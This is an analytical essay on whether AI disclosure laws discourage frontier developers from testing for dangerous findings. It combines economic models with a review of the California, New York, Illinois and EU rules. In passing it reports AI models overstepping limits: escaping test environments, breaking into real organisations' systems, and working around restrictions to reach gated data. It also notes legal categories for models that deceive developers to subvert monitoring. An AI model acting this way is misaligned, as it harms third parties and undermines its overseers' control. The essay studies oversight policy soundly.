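# Whether AI disclosure mandates discourage developers from seeking dangerous findings

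## The argument that a duty to report discourages looking

A disclosure mandate is a legal duty to tell a regulator or the public about test results, risk assessments or incidents. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now impose such duties on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The mandates are meant to narrow a gap in knowledge, because these companies understand their models and the risks much better than any government does.

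A firm that must disclose whatever it learns about its product has a reason to learn less. This objection to disclosure duties predates AI. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, stated that disclosure obligations for consumer goods defeat their own purpose if they discourage so much research and testing that firms have little to disclose. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, make a similar point about AI. If a company has to report only when it does a risk assessment, and no law sets a minimum for that assessment, the company gains by skipping it or doing it less rigorously.

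Search effort is the resources a developer puts into looking for problems, through tests, log reviews and outside testers. Search deterrence is a fall in search effort caused by the duty to disclose what the search finds.

Suppose a developer plans to release a new model in five weeks. Its staff propose a two-week test of how much the model could help someone carry out a biological attack. A cheaper set of written questions has already produced reassuring results, though the staff consider written questions a poor guide. The longer test needs outside specialists, and the developer would have to report a bad result to a regulator. The developer can run the test or release the model based on the written questions.

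### What a developer can find, and how

A dangerous finding is evidence that a model has a hazardous capability, behaves in ways nobody intended, or has weak safeguards. The invented test looks for one hazardous capability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international research agenda, lists others, including cyber, chemical and nuclear knowledge, psychological manipulation, and the ability to do AI research. Unintended behaviour can be more mundane. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude, the company's model, submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee. Weak safeguards are protections that fail or that somebody left switched off, the subject of The Next Web's *Anthropic ran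 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

The most deliberate way to get such findings is an evaluation, a planned test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. The results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort put into drawing out the model's full abilities, so a tester who gives up early makes a model look safer than it is.

Developers can also go back through records they hold. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in which Claude had reached the open internet through a misconfigured environment and gained access to the real systems of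 three organisations. The earliest dated from April, so the evidence had been in the logs for about three months. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the access.

A developer controls its own evaluations and log reviews, but not what outside testers and victims notice. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in August 2026 that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's testing. Hugging Face announced that it had been breached five days before OpenAI identified its own models as the attackers.

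### The four premises

The argument has four premises:

1. The duty to disclose covers only what the developer knows.
2. Disclosing bad news is costly.
3. The developer can choose how hard to look.
4. The added cost of disclosure outweighs the developer's own reasons for looking.

A mandate can reduce the evidence that legislators meant it to produce, but it deters a developer from running a particular test only if all four conditions hold for that developer and that test.

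The argument assumes that a duty to report covers only what the developer knows, which depends on how the law is written. That assumption is weaker in Europe. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the legal research institute LawAI, notes that the EU act requires developers to test their models, including by adversarial testing, so a regulator has grounds to object to a missing test as well as a missing report. California's SB 53 fits the assumption more closely. It gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after "discovering" it, so the deadline doesn't apply to an undiscovered incident. Developers must also publish the results of the catastrophic-risk assessments "they conduct", according to *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Large developers also send the state quarterly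 summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use, and LawAI points out that a developer can limit what the state learns by assessing that risk less thoroughly. In the invented case, a developer that skips the two-week test has only the written questions to summarise.

In comments on a draft report from California's AI working group, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2025), an advocacy group, said that companies may see disclosing hazardous capabilities as a risk to their reputation, and that complying with transparency rules may delay a release. CDT expects both pressures to grow as models become more capable, because a more capable model earns more per week of sales and is more likely to have something alarming to disclose. If CDT is right, companies will be most reluctant to disclose the most important findings.

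Anthropic's disclosure quickly drew press coverage, and PBS News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) appeared the day after the company's own post. Legal exposure is also possible, since a commentary published by LawAI urges prosecutors to test whether the main US computer-fraud statute covers such break-ins. But neither piece shows that disclosure led to a measurable loss or a prosecution. Better evidence on this premise comes from what happened to AI developers after they disclosed, and from hospitals and airlines, which have decades of experience with staff who fear punishment for reporting. The harm to a company also depends on who receives the report. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes the summaries on internal use as confidential, and a confidential report presumably harms a company less than a public one.

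The easiest premise to document is that developers choose how hard they search. In July, Anthropic used an AI agent to search the transcripts, and the search missed a batch. The company found that batch in August while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, more than three thousand times as many as in July. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of these, Claude reviewed them, and the scan found no other case of similar or worse severity. Anthropic chose the size of both searches, and in July an outsider would have had trouble telling that the smaller one fell short.

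Developers also differ in how they test for risks. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks OpenAI first on risk assessment because it runs a broader set of evaluations and uses varied outside testers. A legislature could leave developers less freedom to choose by prescribing tests, but older product rules suggest that prescribed tests may leave gaps. Polinsky and Shavell observe that US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for heavier riders. Most of the evidence on how firms use the discretion such rules leave them comes from chemical, drug and product regulation.

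That leaves the balance of costs and reasons, which is where I would expect most disagreement between careful people to lie.

A developer has its own reasons to run the two-week test. A bad result would let it build safeguards before release, and not knowing would help it little if someone later used the AI model to do harm or an outside tester found the problem first. In Polinsky and Shavell's economic model, information keeps some value for a firm that must disclose it, so the duty deters only tests that cost more than this reduced value.

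How much a duty to report discourages looking also depends on how much it requires. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the three US state laws required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach, and they note that a report need contain little more than a date and a brief summary. Such a light duty should deter very little. The argument is stronger against the broader duties that critics of these laws want. LawAI seems to recognise this, since it proposes both a wider list of reportable incidents and a duty to maintain reasonable detection procedures, to discourage "willful blindness".

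Anthropic's log review shows that a developer's own reasons can be enough to make it look for dangerous findings. The company searched without being ordered to, found break-ins that the victims it reached had missed, and published them. But it searched just after OpenAI's disclosure, when attention to the subject was high, and it is unclear whether any US state law would have required it to report the results. The review is therefore little evidence of how the same developer would behave under a strict duty to report. Environmental law provides a closer test, because some American states gave legal protection to companies that audited themselves and others did not.

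Even where a mandate discourages some developers from looking for hazards, it may leave the regulator better informed. Suppose ten developers face the hypothetical choice, and the test would reveal a hazard in four of their models. With no duty to report, all ten run the test, four discover a hazard, and one of the four tells the regulator. With a duty, five run the test, two discover a hazard, and both report it, so the regulator hears of two hazards instead of one. But two developers that would have discovered a hazard, and could have acted on it, now release their models without knowing about it.

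### Four things that resemble not looking

A regulator who receives no bad news may be facing search deterrence or something else, and the remedies differ.

A developer may run a test, get a bad result and hide it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes carmakers that denied defects during investigations by the US road-safety regulator. One later recalled vehicles for the faults the regulator had identified. Better enforcement can catch such concealment. Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that California's SB 53 has no systematic means of verification, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. Whistleblowers can expose a hidden result, but if the developer never ran the test, they have no result to leak.

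A developer may also run the test with weak elicitation, using few attempts and careless prompts, and get a reassuring result that it can publish. It may do this to avoid a dangerous finding, but inexperience could produce the same result. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls the science of these evaluations nascent and lists more reliable elicitation among the open research problems. A rule that only counts tests would not detect weak elicitation.

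A third possibility is that a developer runs a sound test, gets a mixed result and interprets it in its own favour. This can happen without bad faith. In July Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, largely because Claude had seemed to believe it was in a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that interpretation in September, after concluding that Claude's reasoning was biased towards the simulation theory despite considerable evidence against it. The company blamed its haste to disclose, so pressure to report quickly may encourage generous first interpretations. Companies can also err towards caution. The Next Web reports that Anthropic raised a misalignment risk rating because of uncertainty, while maintaining that its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating.

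Finally, staff may try the model informally, see something worrying and agree not to write it down. The developer then knows, at least through its employees, but an investigator will find no record. The EU act partly addresses this by requiring developers to document serious incidents as well as report them.

### Legal terms for the remedies

Legislators can require developers to look for dangerous findings or reduce the legal risk of looking. An audit privilege keeps the results of a firm's own investigation out of court or enforcement proceedings. Penalty immunity waives or reduces penalties for a violation that the firm itself found, reported and corrected. A safe harbour is any legal protection that applies on stated conditions, in this case that a developer looks for problems and reports them. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes one for developers that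 fear legal liability from taking part in a reporting scheme. These protections make it less risky to disclose bad news.

A testing floor is a minimum set of tests that the law requires a developer to run. If the floor included the two-week test, the hypothetical developer would have to run it. Constructive knowledge is a legal rule that treats a firm as knowing what it should have found out. Under that rule, the developer could still skip the test, but a court might hold it responsible for what the test would have shown.

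## How a duty to disclose changes the value of a test

The hypothetical developer with five weeks left before release will run the two-week test if the result is worth more to it than the test costs. Polinsky and Shavell's model is a way to calculate that value with and without a duty to disclose. The model concerns consumer goods that harm their buyers. A biological attack doesn't fit that description well, so several assumptions need changing before the results apply to AI.

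### A firm that can pay to learn its product's harm

In the model, each firm sells a different product and starts out not knowing h, the product's expected harm per unit. It can learn h exactly by paying k, which varies from firm to firm. A firm that knows h can prove it to buyers, for example by having a reputable outsider attest to the test results. Buyers know how likely each value of h is but can't see whether a particular firm has tested. They buy if the product is worth more to them than its price plus the harm they expect from it.

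Write π(h) for the firm's profit when buyers believe the harm is h, and E for an average weighted by probability. Under a duty to disclose, a silent firm must be one that hasn't tested, so buyers expect the average harm, E(h), and the firm earns π(E(h)). A firm that tests earns more or less than that depending on the result, and its profit averages E(π(h)). The value of the test to the firm is the difference:

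E(π(h)) − π(E(h))

In an example with invented numbers, buyers' values for the product range evenly from 0 to 1, production costs nothing, and the harm is either 0 or 0.8, with equal chance. If buyers expect harm h, a fraction 1 − h − p of them will buy at price p, so the firm does best to charge (1 − h)/2 and earns a profit of (1 − h)²/4. A firm that tests earns 0.25 if the product turns out harmless and 0.01 if it turns out harmful, an average of 0.13. If the firm doesn't test, buyers expect harm of 0.4 and it earns 0.09, so the test is worth 0.04.

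Even under a duty to publish bad results, a firm gains from testing because it can adjust its sales to what it finds. An untested firm charges 0.3 and sells to 30% of buyers. If it tested and still sold to the same 30%, it could charge 0.7 for a harmless product but would have to pay buyers 0.1 each to take a harmful one. Its average profit would remain 0.09. It earns more by selling more of the harmless product and less of the harmful one. Polinsky and Shavell use this argument to prove that the test always has a positive value in their model, before subtracting its cost.

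Without a duty to disclose, a firm can publish a good result and keep quiet about a bad one. Suppose half the firms test. The silent firms are the half that didn't test and the quarter of all firms that tested and found harm. Buyers can't tell these two groups apart, so they expect harm of about 0.53 from any silent firm, and a silent firm earns about 0.054. Testing gives a firm an even chance of earning 0.25 instead of 0.054, so the test is worth about 0.098.

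| | With a duty to disclose | Without a duty |
|---|---|---|
| Profit if the firm tests and finds no harm | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Profit if the firm tests and finds harm of 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.054 |
| Profit if the firm does not test | 0.09 | 0.054 |
| Value of the test, before its cost | 0.04 | 0.098 |

In the model, a test is always worth more to a firm when it has no duty to disclose the result. Without the duty, the firm can hide a bad result. Buyers also suspect every silent firm of hiding something, so a firm that hasn't tested earns less. In the illustration, this suspicion accounts for 0.036 of the difference in the test's value, and the freedom to hide bad results accounts for 0.022. A duty to disclose removes the suspicion, so an untested firm earns more.

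Firms whose tests cost between 0.04 and 0.098 stop testing once they have a duty to disclose. Suppose a quarter of firms can test for 0.02, a quarter for 0.07, and the rest for 0.15. Without the duty, firms that pay 0.02 or 0.07 test, and these are the half assumed above. With the duty, only those that pay 0.02 still test. The share of firms that know their product is harmful falls from a quarter to an eighth, but buyers now hear about all of that eighth instead of hearing about none.

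### Why silence does not give a firm away

An older argument suggests that a duty to disclose should be unnecessary. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure About Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) argued that firms that know their product's quality will all end up disclosing it. Golding (1982) explains the steps in *Disclosure of Product Quality Under Imperfect Information*, a working paper from the US Federal Trade Commission. If no firm discloses, buyers pay every firm a price for average quality, so firms with better than average products gain by proving it. Only the bottom half then stays silent, so buyers lower their estimate of silent firms, and the better firms in that half now gain by disclosing. This process, which economists call unraveling, continues until only the worst firm has nothing to gain by disclosing.

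Unraveling stops early if some firms don't know their own quality. Golding assumed that some tests are inconclusive and that a firm with a bad result can pretend its test was one of them. Firms then hide every result below a cut-off. By Golding's equation, if a quarter of tests are inconclusive, firms hide results from the bottom third of the quality range. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a firm can hide a bad result by passing for one that never tested. A firm that has found harm of 0.8 would earn 0.054 by doing this and 0.01 by disclosing the harm.

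The untested firms would like to prove their ignorance, since that would raise their profit to 0.09. Polinsky and Shavell assume that they can't, because no private auditor could establish what a firm doesn't know. They also assume that the state can find out what firms know, at least some of the time, because otherwise it couldn't enforce a duty to disclose. They admit some tension between these assumptions, but answer that the state can subpoena documents and compel testimony under oath.

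If an AI regulator lacked those powers or never used them, developers could still hide bad results, so they would have little reason to test less than they would without a duty to disclose. Mandates would therefore discourage testing mainly when they are enforced.

### When each rule leaves society better off

Disclosure helps buyers decide once firms have the information, but the lost testing may outweigh that benefit. In the illustration, the test is worth 0.08 to society if everyone learns the result and the right people then buy. Under the duty, the firm gains only half of that because buyers keep some of the benefit. Polinsky and Shavell show that the firm's share is always half when demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. A test that costs 0.07 would therefore be worth running for society, but no firm would run it under the duty. Without the duty, firms can test too much,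 since a firm will pay up to 0.098 for a test worth 0.08.

Polinsky and Shavell give one example in which a duty to disclose raises welfare and one in which it lowers welfare. In both, nine in ten buyers value the product at 5 and the rest at 7, harm is either 4 or 6, and a test costs half the firms 0.2 and the other half 1. If harm is low 80% of the time, the same firms test under both rules, and the duty leads to better purchases. Welfare is 0.79 with the duty and 0.70 without it. If harm is low only 25% of the time, no firm tests under the duty, while the firms with cheap tests still test if they can withhold the results. Welfare is then 0.15 with the duty and about 0.163 without it. Polinsky and Shavell couldn't find a simple condition for when each rule gives higher welfare.

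Letting firms keep quiet is beneficial only because some firms discover that their product is safer than buyers thought, say so, and make sales they otherwise wouldn't have made. That benefit should matter little to a legislator who wants to hear about biological hazards. The model gives much stronger support to the prediction that a mandate will reduce testing than to the conclusion that legislators should drop the mandate.

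The idea that a right to silence encourages search goes back at least to Kronman's informal argument in *Mistake, Disclosure, Information, and the Law of Contracts* (1978). Kronman distinguished information that people search for deliberately from information they come across by chance. *Mistake in Contract*, a later survey, explains that only deliberate search needs legal protection as an incentive, since nobody decides how much to learn by accident. For AI, this suggests that a duty to report incidents a developer learns of without looking, such as through a victim's complaint, should discourage search less than a duty to report the results of planned evaluations.

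Farrell's *Voluntary disclosure* (1985) and Shavell's *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994) model the idea formally. Shavell still concluded that sellers should have to disclose, because sellers allowed to withhold information spend too much on acquiring it. Golding had reached a similar result, that firms allowed to withhold information never test too little and may test too much.

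In *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, Bar-Gill and Porat (2017) trace Shavell's conclusion to the assumption that the seller has all the bargaining power. Such a seller captures the whole value of the information, so it searches as much as it should even under a duty to disclose. The firm in Polinsky and Shavell's model captures only part of the value and searches too little. A mandate therefore deters useful testing more when the firm paying for the test captures less of the benefit. An AI developer probably captures a small part of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe.

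### A penalty for a known bad result

So far a bad result has cost the firm only sales. Suppose a firm also faces a penalty L, such as a fine, a lawsuit or damage to its reputation, but only if it has a known bad result. A firm that tests has an even chance of incurring the penalty, so under the duty the test is worth 0.04 − L/2. If L exceeds 0.08, that value is negative and the firm would refuse even a free test. Pfaff and Sanchirico modelled environmental self-audits along similar lines.

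This result assumes that the firm can't escape the penalty by dropping the product. If it can, it earns nothing after a bad result and 0.25 after a good one, an average of 0.125. That is still 0.035 more than an untested firm earns, however large L is. The hypothetical developer is partly in this position, because it could hold the model back or add safeguards after a bad biological result. Anthropic had no such option when it reviewed its logs and found break-ins that had already happened. All else equal, a penalty should therefore discourage developers from searching past records more than from testing unreleased models.

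A regulator also has to decide how hard to punish firms that conceal results. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, modelled an agency that inspects silent firms and fines those it catches hiding a bad result. A firm reports honestly if the fine multiplied by the chance of detection is at least as large as the profit from silence multiplied by the chance of escaping. Stricter enforcement reduces concealment, but it also reduces search.

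Inspections further reduce firms' incentive to test. When an inspector finds nothing, the public becomes more confident in the product, and an untested firm benefits from that confidence without paying for a test. Dahm and colleagues give an example in which several markets share one enforcement policy, and strict enforcement would end testing altogether in one of them. The best fine in this example is smaller than the largest available one.

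Heavier penalties may not even make firms disclose more of the information they already have. In Dye's (2017) model in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, sellers disclose less often when the damages for withholding information are higher or detection is more likely.

### Harm to people who are not customers

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a firm profits from a good test result because customers who would otherwise fear for themselves will pay more. Most customers of an AI company have no such fear about a biological attack, since the victims would mostly be other people. If customers bear none of the harm, a test result doesn't affect what they will pay. The test is then worth nothing to the firm, with or without a duty to disclose, and any penalty makes its value negative.

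If buyers bear some of the harm, the test keeps some value under the duty. In the illustration, that value is proportional to the square of the buyers' share. If they bear a quarter of the harm, the test is worth a sixteenth as much, or 0.0025, and a penalty above 0.005 is enough to cancel that. The argument for search deterrence is therefore stronger for AI than for the products that Polinsky and Shavell had in mind.

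Some AI customers pay for safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), businesses that build on an AI model bear costs when it behaves unsafely, so they will pay more for a safer one. The paper also finds that competition between those businesses generally leads to more investment in safety. This incentive seems realistic for a model that might leak a client's data or submit the wrong form. It gives developers a weaker reason to test whether a model would help someone make biological weapons, because a customer's own losses would be a small part of the total.

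The buyer's decision may also be all or nothing, which changes the result even when buyers bear the whole harm. Suppose a customer will buy at a fixed price if the product has at least a 40% chance of being safe, and currently puts that chance at 50%. The firm already has the sale, so if it must disclose what it finds, a test can only lose it the customer, which will happen half the time. Dahm and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that firms may stop testing under a duty to disclose, even without a penalty. A developer is in much the same position if its customers are already satisfied by the results of cheap written questions.

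### What liability changes

Strict liability makes a firm pay for the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Buyers who know they will be compensated don't care how risky the product is, so the firm gains nothing by hiding a bad result. Polinsky and Shavell show that the two disclosure rules then have the same effect. In the illustration, harm becomes a production cost of 0 or 0.8, and learning the true cost before setting a price is worth 0.04 with or without a duty to disclose. The same calculation applies if the victims are strangers whom the firm must compensate, so strict liability could restore the reason to test that disappears when buyers bear no harm.

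Under negligence rules, a firm pays damages only if it took too little care. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, firms take exactly the care courts require, so they never pay, and disclosure works as it would without liability. Real courts are less predictable, and a bad test result might become evidence that a developer released a model carelessly. The risk of a lawsuit would then discourage testing, as the penalty L does.

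Strict liability also works less well if damages exceed what the firm can pay. Suppose the victims are strangers and the firm can pay for only a quarter of the harm. The test is then worth 0.0025 to the firm, the same as when buyers bear a quarter of the harm themselves. If the victims are buyers, they bear the rest of the loss, so they care about risk again and the firm has a reason to hide bad results. This problem is most serious for catastrophes, which are the subject of California's risk assessments.

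Insurance may not fill the gap. *The judgment proof problem* (1986) gives the example of an injurer who buys $100,000 of cover but could never have paid $70,000 of that liability itself. Seven-tenths of the premium therefore pays for protection the injurer didn't need, so it may reasonably buy less cover or none.

Legal scholars distinguish firms that can't pay damages from firms that are never brought to court. *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, calls the second problem the "disappearing defendant". AI developers face a version of it. The organisations that Anthropic reached after its July log review could hardly have sued before it told them about the break-ins. A developer in that position makes a lawsuit possible by searching its own logs. Strict liability alone doesn't remove that reason to avoid looking, because the developer pays nothing as long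 as nobody connects it to the harm.

The economics here is less developed than the basic model. *Economic Analysis of Products Liability* (2015), a survey of the theory, omits two topics for lack of space: harm to people who are not consumers, and firms that can't pay their damages.

### Developers that already have suspicions

In the basic model, all firms start out equally ignorant of their own risk. Polinsky and Shavell observe in a note that if firms have some prior idea of that risk, buyers will expect above-average harm from a firm that chooses not to test. This makes not testing less attractive, so for some firms the duty to disclose is less of a deterrent to testing.

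The suspicion may prompt the wrong firms to test, though, namely those least likely to find harm. In a modified version of the illustration, half the firms know their product has a one-in-four chance of being harmful, and the other half know the chance is three in four. Buyers can't tell which is which, every test costs 0.05, and firms must disclose their results. The optimistic firms test, so buyers conclude that a silent firm is a pessimistic one and expect harm of 0.6 from it, which leaves it a profit of 0.04. Before the cost of the test, testing raises an optimistic firm's expected profit by 0.15 but would raise a pessimistic firm's by only 0.03, so the pessimistic firms don't test.

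A penalty widens the gap, because a pessimistic firm is three times as likely to incur it. When L is 0.08, the test is worth 0.13 to an optimistic firm and −0.03 to a pessimistic one.

Bar-Gill and Porat describe the same pattern in house sales. An owner who has lived in a house for ten years may suspect there is water under the foundations, and could hire a surveyor to find out. If owners must disclose the survey, those with good houses pay for surveys they don't need so that buyers won't think the houses are bad. Owners with reason to worry skip the survey and hope buyers will assume their houses are average. If the point of a survey is to find water damage and fix it, surveys are then done too often on good houses and not often enough on bad ones.

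Outsiders also have to know what a developer chose not to do before they can be suspicious of it. In the invented case, a specialist might read the published summary of the written questions and ask why nobody ran the longer test, but most customers wouldn't. A developer whose staff had seen something worrying in informal trials would have more reason than its competitors to use only the written questions, and its published summary might look much like theirs.

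### Findings that guide repairs

In the basic model, test results affect only what people buy and at what price, but AI developers can also use them to fix their systems. Suppose a firm that finds harm of 0.8 can remove it before sale for 0.1. It then earns 0.15 after a bad result and 0.25 after a good one, so the test is worth 0.11. That figure is the same with and without a duty to disclose, because a firm that repairs every fault it finds has no bad news to hide, and buyers can infer from its silence that it hasn't tested.

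A penalty can restore the deterrent effect, depending on which firms it applies to. If L applies to any firm that ever had a bad result, even one that has since fixed the problem, the test loses all its value once L exceeds 0.22, compared with a threshold of 0.08 without repairs. If L applies only to firms that leave the problem in place, it has no effect on testing here, because every firm that finds harm removes it.

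This favourable result depends on the repair being cheap and on buyers paying more for the repaired model. The developer may be able to block a model's dangerous answers fairly cheaply, but removing the underlying ability could be much harder. If the harm falls on strangers, buyers won't pay more for the repaired model, and the developer won't bear the loss if those strangers can't make it pay compensation.

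When a mandate deters a test, society also loses more if the test would have led to repairs. When Bar-Gill and Porat allow sellers to invest in an asset before selling it, letting sellers keep quiet can become the better rule, because the extra investigation leads to useful work. They also consider a compromise that requires sellers to disclose their findings, but only after the sale. Sellers then investigate more than if they had to disclose before the sale, but less than if they could keep quiet. An AI law could similarly let developers respond to a finding before reporting it, but users would have no warning in the meantime.

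### Models and evidence that point the other way

Bad results can come to light without a duty to disclose. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2009), in *Trials, Tricks and Transparency*, modelled drug companies that decide whether to run clinical trials on medicines already on sale. Forcing companies to register every trial and reveal its results leads to fewer trials, as Polinsky and Shavell would predict. But a voluntary database of results can lead to more trials than having no rules, if doctors read it sceptically.

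The database works because it lets a company prove that a trial was inconclusive. Doctors who expected a trial can then treat a missing entry as evidence of a bad result. Since that is the worst impression a company can give, it runs the trial and posts whatever it finds. Unraveling returns because the company can no longer use ignorance as an excuse for silence. If doctors can't judge which trials to expect, the database loses its advantage, and Dahm and colleagues find that none of the remaining policies is clearly best.

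For AI, the equivalent would be a public list of standard tests on which outsiders treated every missing result as a failure. This would require customers or regulators who knew which tests a developer could reasonably have run and were willing to penalise missing results.

Deliberate ignorance is harder to maintain when tests are cheap. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) models a firm that can choose what to disclose. The firm would like to commit to learning nothing, but it investigates anyway when it can do so secretly and at low cost, and the public benefits. Automated log reviews may be making AI developers more likely to investigate in the same way, although the model allows the firm to withhold bad findings.

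One firm's findings can also change what other firms do. Polinsky and Shavell exclude this effect by assuming that every firm has a different product. Frontier models are more alike than that, and Anthropic searched its logs just after OpenAI disclosed a breach. By making one company disclose its findings, a mandate can therefore prompt searches at other companies that had nothing to report.

Evidence from drug development suggests that these effects are large enough to make changes in testing hard to interpret. *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation*, by Hsu, Lee and colleagues, examines a 2007 US law that required companies to publish detailed trial results. Companies then suspended more projects and started fewer new ones, mainly because they were learning from their rivals' failures. Wang's *Learning from Failure* examines a later rule that extended the duty to trials of unapproved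 products, and finds that the number of new trials rose, mostly for existing drugs. A company that cancels a trial because a rival has published a failure isn't avoiding knowledge, so a fall in testing after a mandate is weak evidence of search deterrence unless researchers can also establish why the firms stopped.

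## What AI laws require developers to test and to report

A duty to disclose can deter a developer from running a test only if skipping the test avoids the duty. That depends on what triggers the duty. Some duties apply after an event, such as an injury, while others apply only if the developer has obtained a test result. A law can also require the test itself, which makes skipping it a violation.

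### The laws and whom they cover

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives its effective date as 1 January 2026. New York's law is the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate), which the legislature rewrote in 2026. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly). The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, so what developers did in 2026 provides evidence about the Californian and European rules but little about these two.

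The three state laws cover anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply to "large" frontier developers, defined as those whose revenues, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Under the EU AI Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the state threshold.

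No federal law covers what these statutes leave out. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) reports that a US company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear obligation to disclose it if there is no data breach, consumer harm or effect on investors. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it matters to investors.

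| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: report a critical safety incident | An event the developer has discovered | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York and Illinois: report a critical safety incident | An event the developer has reason to believe occurred | 72 hours | A state office; in Illinois also the attorney general |
| All three states: summarise assessments of a model's catastrophic risks | A result | By the release date | The public, with redactions |
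| All three states: summarise assessments of risk from internal use | A result | Every three months, or on another schedule | A state agency, in confidence |
| EU: report a serious incident | An event the developer is aware of | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | The EU's AI Office |
| EU: evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing | None: the test is compulsory | By release, with later updates | The AI Office |

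All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois can fine one $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but these penalties don't apply to them. European fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

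Weak enforcement tempts firms to hide bad results more than to avoid finding them, so with fines capped at $1 million, concealment is the greater worry. However, a developer's employees and reputation may constrain it more than the fine does.

California, New York and Illinois all exempt incident reports and the internal-use summaries from public-records requests. California's agency may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, and New York's must consider sending reports to the attorney general. Illinois developers must send incident reports directly to the attorney general, the only official who can sue them under the state's act. The public-records exemptions don't stop a plaintiff from demanding the same documents in a lawsuit, and California's SB 53 contains no audit privilege that would block such a demand.

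SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous channel for employees' safety concerns and to brief their officers and directors on it every quarter. *More on SB 53*, a critique written before the bill passed, objected to the briefings. It predicted that plaintiffs would use them as evidence that the board knew of a danger, and that companies would respond by treating the process as a formality. It proposed protecting the briefings with legal privilege. The enacted law keeps them, with an exception where an employee accuses an officer or director.

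### The four kinds of critical safety incident

The states define a critical safety incident in nearly identical words. It is any of these:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
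- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage.

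If the hypothetical developer's two-week biological test shows only that the model could help an attacker, the result is therefore not a critical safety incident, because nobody has been hurt and the model has deceived no one. The developer would have to disclose that result only in its summaries of risk assessments.

Three of the four incident categories require harm. This was partly a late concession to the bill's opponents, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The amendments it lists limited some categories to incidents with actual harm, cut the maximum fine from $10 million and dropped independent audits that were to start in 2030. Arnold and Llerena complain that a law confined to mass casualties or enormous damage gives the government little information it wouldn't already have.

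That weakness also limits search deterrence. A developer can't hide a disaster from the public by reviewing fewer logs, but outsiders may not notice the model's part in it. If someone used a chatbot to plan an attack and then deleted the conversation, the only remaining record might be on the developer's servers, and a developer that never checked them would have nothing to report. Duties triggered by harm can thus discourage a developer from investigating its model's contribution, though probably not from testing a model before release.

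### What counts as discovering an incident

California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from "discovering" the incident, but SB 53 doesn't define that word in the text archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A developer could argue that it hadn't discovered an incident until its lawyers decided that the events met the definition of one.

New York and Illinois rule out that argument. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) starts the 72-hour period when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. Illinois uses only the reasonable-belief test. Once staff have read a transcript that plainly shows an incident, managers can't delay the deadline by declining to conclude that one occurred.

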